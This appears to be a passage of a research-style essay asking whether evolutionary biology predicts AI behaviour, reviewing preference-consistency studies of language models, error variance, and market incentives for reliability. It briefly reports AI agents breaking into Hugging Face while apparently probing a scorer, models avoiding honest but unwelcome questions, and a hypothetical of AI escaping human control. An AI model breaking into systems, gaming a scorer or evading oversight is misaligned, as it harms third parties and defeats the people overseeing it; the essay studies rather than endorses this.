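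Developers advertise benchmark scores prominently. The opening of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes scores of 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws. It also calls the model the company's most aligned, so OpenAI evidently thinks that safety attracts customers too. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasized professional work and lower cost. Competing on many benchmarks at once favors a broad range of skills, but it puts much less pressure on how a model behaves in rare or hostile conditions, which may not appear in any of the benchmarks.

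Customers often can't see reliability in such conditions when they choose. Consider two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 96% | 94% |
| Serious failures | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Chance of seeing a serious failure in a trial of 200 tasks | 2% | 0.2% |
| Serious failures in a million tasks | 100 | 10 |

A customer who tries each model on 200 tasks will probably see no serious failure from either, and is likely to prefer A. Over a million tasks, A completes 20,000 more than B but causes 90 more serious failures. B is the better choice if one serious failure does more damage than about 222 completed tasks are worth. A large company that keeps good records might discover this. A small one probably won't, unless customers share what they learn, as airlines and their regulators do after an accident.

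Customers may also want less caution than the developer built in. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the new model may stop and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's guide suggests that, for work that can run unattended, customers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and carry on, but to check before doing anything destructive. This seems a sensible compromise, but it also means customers can lower some of the model's caution in their prompts if the pauses slow them down.

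The market is least likely to reward reliability when the damage falls on someone other than the customer. Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about an airline's safety record because they are on the plane if it crashes. Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that broke into it, so it could not choose safer ones. Developers would have more reason to prevent such harm if they had to pay for it. Boudry and Friederich therefore count liability law, along with regulation and consumer preferences, among the pressures that can make a competitive industry safer.

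## How much does biology add once AI systems can be studied directly?

A direct test of an existing AI system usually provides better evidence about it than anything we know about organisms. Biology is more useful for predicting what future AI systems will be like, but its value still depends on how well we understand why organisms evolved to hedge against risk.

### When is an outcome of evolution evidence about AI?

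Pope sets a strict standard in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, under which an outcome of evolution is no evidence about AI if we understand the mechanism behind it and AI development lacks that mechanism. He applies this standard to forecasts of how fast AI abilities will grow, but it also applies to hedging.

He illustrates this with an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other manufacturers worry that theirs will too, until they discover that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns who use armed landmines as hubcaps. A manufacturer that doesn't use landmines as hubcaps has nothing to learn from the explosions. It might learn the wrong lesson and put armor between the driver and the wheels when the danger is the fuel tank.

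Critics reply that this standard would rule out most reasoning from comparable cases, since two cases rarely share all their mechanisms. They add that if evolution had turned out differently, we would have different expectations about AI, so its actual outcome must be some evidence about AI.

We can test both positions on bacterial persisters, the dormant cells that survive antibiotics. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that selection of every kind, including training selection, tends to produce hedged designs. If that idea is true, the probability that bacteria have persisters is, say, 99 percent. The table shows how learning that persisters exist should change the person's estimate, depending on how likely persisters would be if the idea were false.

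| Chance of persisters if the idea is false | Estimate after finding persisters | Estimate if there had been none |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 17% |
| 60% | 62% | 2% |

The first row applies if biologists know that something specific to bacterial life, such as repeated exposure to antibiotics, is enough to produce persisters. Finding persisters then raises the estimate by only one point, so Pope is almost exactly right. The critics are also right that we would have learned a lot from finding no persisters, but that outcome was so unlikely that we learn very little from ruling it out.

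The second row, where the cause is uncertain, is closer to the truth because biologists still disagree about whether persisters are a strategy or a fault. Pope's standard begins with "if we understand the mechanism," and for many biological reserves we don't. The evidence in those cases is weak but has some value, and more examples strengthen it only slowly. Ten species of desert plant with dormant seed may all be responding to unreliable rain, in which case they provide little more evidence than one species would.

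### Does the comparison predict anything?

A discussion called *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists facts about machine learning that fit the comparison with evolution. These are some of them:

| In machine learning | In evolution |
|---|---|
| Some models fit their training data so closely that they fail on new data | Some species fit one niche so closely that they do badly elsewhere |
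| A model trained on a new task often loses skills from the old one | A species in a new environment often loses structures it no longer uses |
| Training works best at a moderate learning rate | Adaptation works best at a moderate mutation rate |
| Nearly every model fails on some specially designed input | Some chemical will poison or sterilize nearly any organism |
| Training against attacks makes a model tougher but usually worse overall | Resistant bacteria survive an antibiotic but lose to ordinary bacteria without it |

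The last row comes closest to the definition of a hedged design, but it doesn't always hold. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy in image classifiers but not in most of Howe and colleagues' text classifiers. Biology has exceptions too, such as the RNA mutant that resisted a copying inhibitor at no measurable disadvantage. Someone relying on the comparison could have explained either classifier result afterward, but would have had trouble predicting the one for text.

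One participant in the discussion objects that fitting known facts is poor evidence of predictive power. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a training run, for example, and the participant knows of no equivalent in evolution. Someone answers that complex organisms have lower mutation rates, so a clever observer might have predicted that the learning rate should fall as a model becomes more complex. But per base and per generation, humans mutate dozens of times as fast as *E. coli*, and an observer starting from that fact would have predicted the opposite.

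The same participant thinks the brain is a better guide than evolution. The brain helped to inspire convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognize images, and experience replay, in which a system relearns from stored experiences. The participant knows of no such contribution from evolution, though dropout may be one, since Hinton's group compared it to sexual reproduction. The comparison's defender suggests that evolution might be a good basis for predicting general facts about trained models, even if it rarely inspires new designs.

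Knowing how networks work can also show where the comparison with biology is misleading. A single mutation can set off a chain of millions of chemical and developmental steps, and a longer chain doesn't require a longer genome. A typical language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so gradient descent is limited to solutions with fairly few sequential steps. A solution that is simple to encode in a genome can therefore be impossible to carry out in a single pass through a network.

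Another participant calls the comparison excellent but accepts that enough detail about deep learning would "screen off" its usefulness, meaning that the comparison would then add nothing. Similarly, if you have already dug up and counted a plant's dormant seeds, knowing the habits of related plants won't improve your count. This participant doubts that we have enough detail yet, but researchers have begun to measure the behavior of current models directly.

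### Do language models rank outcomes consistently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 language models rank outcomes consistently, as a unified maximizer must. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the one listed first.

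To turn these choices into a ranking, they gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

chance of choosing *x* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73 percent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

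The fit improved with scale. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices between each pair. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

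These were mostly stated preferences, which had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. They also found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Developers would not want some of these preferences. For example, the models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The measured effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time.

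Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences. For example, models favored the shorter version of a tedious task, although developers often reward them for doing tedious work. Models may have picked up this preference partly from human text, in which people complain about tedium. Either way, these preferences resemble traits that change in farm animals when breeders select for other traits.

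### Consistent by one test, inconsistent by another

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) doubt that a good fit shows coherent values. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking that the order was clear, they kept 100 of these "ladders." They then compared every version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model values whatever improves from one rung to the next, it should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one against the same alternative.

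On average, the models passed this test in 59.5 percent of cases, and the best result was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the researchers compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. Size did not reliably help, as the results for three OpenAI models show:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
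|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is harsh because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps between the seven rungs had an independent 92 percent chance of going the right way, a model would pass about 60 percent of the time, so the average result is compatible with a ranking that is right at most steps. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects all seven rungs every time has no dips and therefore passes. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed unusually little from rung to rung.

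The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Large models rarely have circular preferences among very different outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), but their preferences between similar outcomes are unreliable. An agent that precisely maximized one ranking would need to avoid circular preferences and also rank similar outcomes reliably.

Models' preferences also shift with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed much the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

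An agent could lose a lot from a shift of that size. Suppose a model would trade ten units of Y for one unit of X in one context, and trade that unit of X back for four units of Y in another. Anyone who could switch the context could take six units of Y from the model with each pair of trades.

The shifts don't prove that a model lacks a single ranking, since a model that consistently tried to write suitable text might choose differently for a news article than for a video script. But they do show that researchers can't infer such a ranking from questions asked in a single setting. Greater capability didn't make the rankings more stable. In a part of the study about countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 15.

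A ranking could also be consistent but have little influence on behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

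Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for one it ranked low in 51.2 percent of cases, which is close to chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. The stakes did have an effect when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no stated outcome, probably because developers had trained the models to avoid helping such causes.

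This result is not decisive, because a maximizer that didn't believe the sponsor's promise would also make no extra effort. But anyone who expects fitted rankings to work as goals has to explain why they had no detectable effect here. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences predicted its donation advice and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on its task performance.

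### Do models fail in the same way every time?

If a model pursued the wrong goal consistently, repeating a task should produce similar failures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the target, and variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. If an archer's arrows all land 3 centimeters to the left of the target, the squared error is 9, all from bias. If they land equally often 3 centimeters to the left and to the right, the squared error is still 9, but it all comes from variance. The study's main measure is the erratic share of the error, which is variance divided by total error.

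They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the erratic share became. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty was not the whole explanation, because long attempts at a question were more erratic than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate.

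As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

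The erratic share is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 while variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but the erratic share rises from 50 to 80 percent.

The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched those targets fairly well. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example, since many of them seemed to be trying to understand the same scorer. The models in the study are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued.

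Erratic failure differs from hedging, though the two are sometimes confused because both make behavior vary. Varied seeds protect a plant's lineage, but a model that makes a different mistake each time gets no such protection unless something combines its attempts or picks out the good ones. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, and the study confirmed this effect on science questions. But averaging usually can't help once a model has taken an action such as deleting a file.

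### Does training narrow what models produce?

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, for example, GRPO noticeably narrowed the range of correct answers that two of three models could find.

Models also resemble each other, according to two studies cited by Wang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models repeat themselves and give similar answers to one another. Jiang and colleagues blame training on human feedback, which they argue rewards consensus and penalizes diversity. Wenger and Kenett found that answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people.

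Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences were more alike among larger models, and they suspect overlapping pretraining data is responsible. To separate the explanations, researchers could measure how similar several companies' models are before and after reinforcement learning.

How similar models are also depends on what they are doing. In the study of chosen tasks, the typical correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 for kinds of questions but only 0.5 to 0.6 for kinds of jobs. A group of models might therefore protect better against a shared mistake in some kinds of work than in others.

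Wang and colleagues also cite work by Buchanan and Foster that found every model tested was averse to economic risk, though to very different degrees. This finding does not count against unified maximization, even though giving up some average gain to avoid a bad result looks like hedging. An agent that prefers a certain $45 to a 50 percent chance of $100 may value each extra dollar less than the one before, and a single ranking of outcomes can express that.

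### Consistent preferences and broad skills

None of the preference studies measured how well models cope with unfamiliar conditions, which is separate from how consistent their preferences are. A chess program can rank every position by its chance of winning and be unable to do anything else, while a language model can write in dozens of languages and still express different preferences when the question changes.

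Results on the ladder test can differ widely from what a model's general capability or knowledge would suggest. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0 percent of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the far more capable GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed 10.1 percent of the time, although models acquire much of their broad knowledge during pretraining.

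To test the breadth of a system's robustness, researchers have to change the conditions it works under and measure its performance. Howe and colleagues did this by moving the attack on their text classifiers from the end of a message to the beginning. The test revealed a gap in the classifiers' robustness but did not show whether they had goals.

Inconsistent preferences are some evidence that a model isn't maximizing a single objective, but they don't show that it is hedged, because a model may be both inconsistent and fragile. There is still little direct evidence of hedging in large language models, because such evidence must show that they gave up performance in common conditions to do better in others.

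### Where biology still helps

Suppose someone's knowledge of biology counts as much as having examined four AI systems and found three of them hedged. If researchers then test 40 real systems and find 10 hedged, the combined estimate is 13 out of 44, or about 30 percent. The tests alone would give 25 percent, so biology adds little. However, direct tests are less informative when the system we care about differs from the ones we tested.

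Now suppose the question is about a future system so different that those 40 tests are worth only four. The combined estimate becomes 4 out of 8, or 50 percent, and half the weight comes from biology. The figure of four systems for the biological evidence is invented, and Pope would put it near zero. But the calculation shows why a comparison that is almost useless for current models could still influence a forecast about future ones.

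Biology is most informative about future AI systems that would face the conditions organisms live under, such as programs that had escaped human control and survived on their own. It is less informative about systems that improve AI research. Pope points out that humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, so human evolution contains no example of this kind of self-improvement.

Biology can also suggest which training conditions to vary, even when it can't predict the result. For example, the case of the plants in the valley suggests testing whether multiplying rewards instead of adding them changes which models are favored.

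A researcher could train four versions of a small model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation:

| | Each batch mixes all conditions | Each batch comes from one condition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize average reward | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Maximize the average logarithm of reward | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If multiplication is what matters, versions 3 and 4 should perform more evenly than versions 1 and 2. If Ferretti and colleagues are right about batches from a single source, versions 2 and 4 should do better in conditions none of the models trained on. The model would have to be too small to master every condition, because otherwise all four versions might do equally well.

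The researcher would also need to record performance in the most common condition. If version 3 did better than version 1 in rare conditions but worse in common ones, the logarithmic objective would have produced a hedged design, whereas if version 3 did better in both, the objective would have produced a better model overall.
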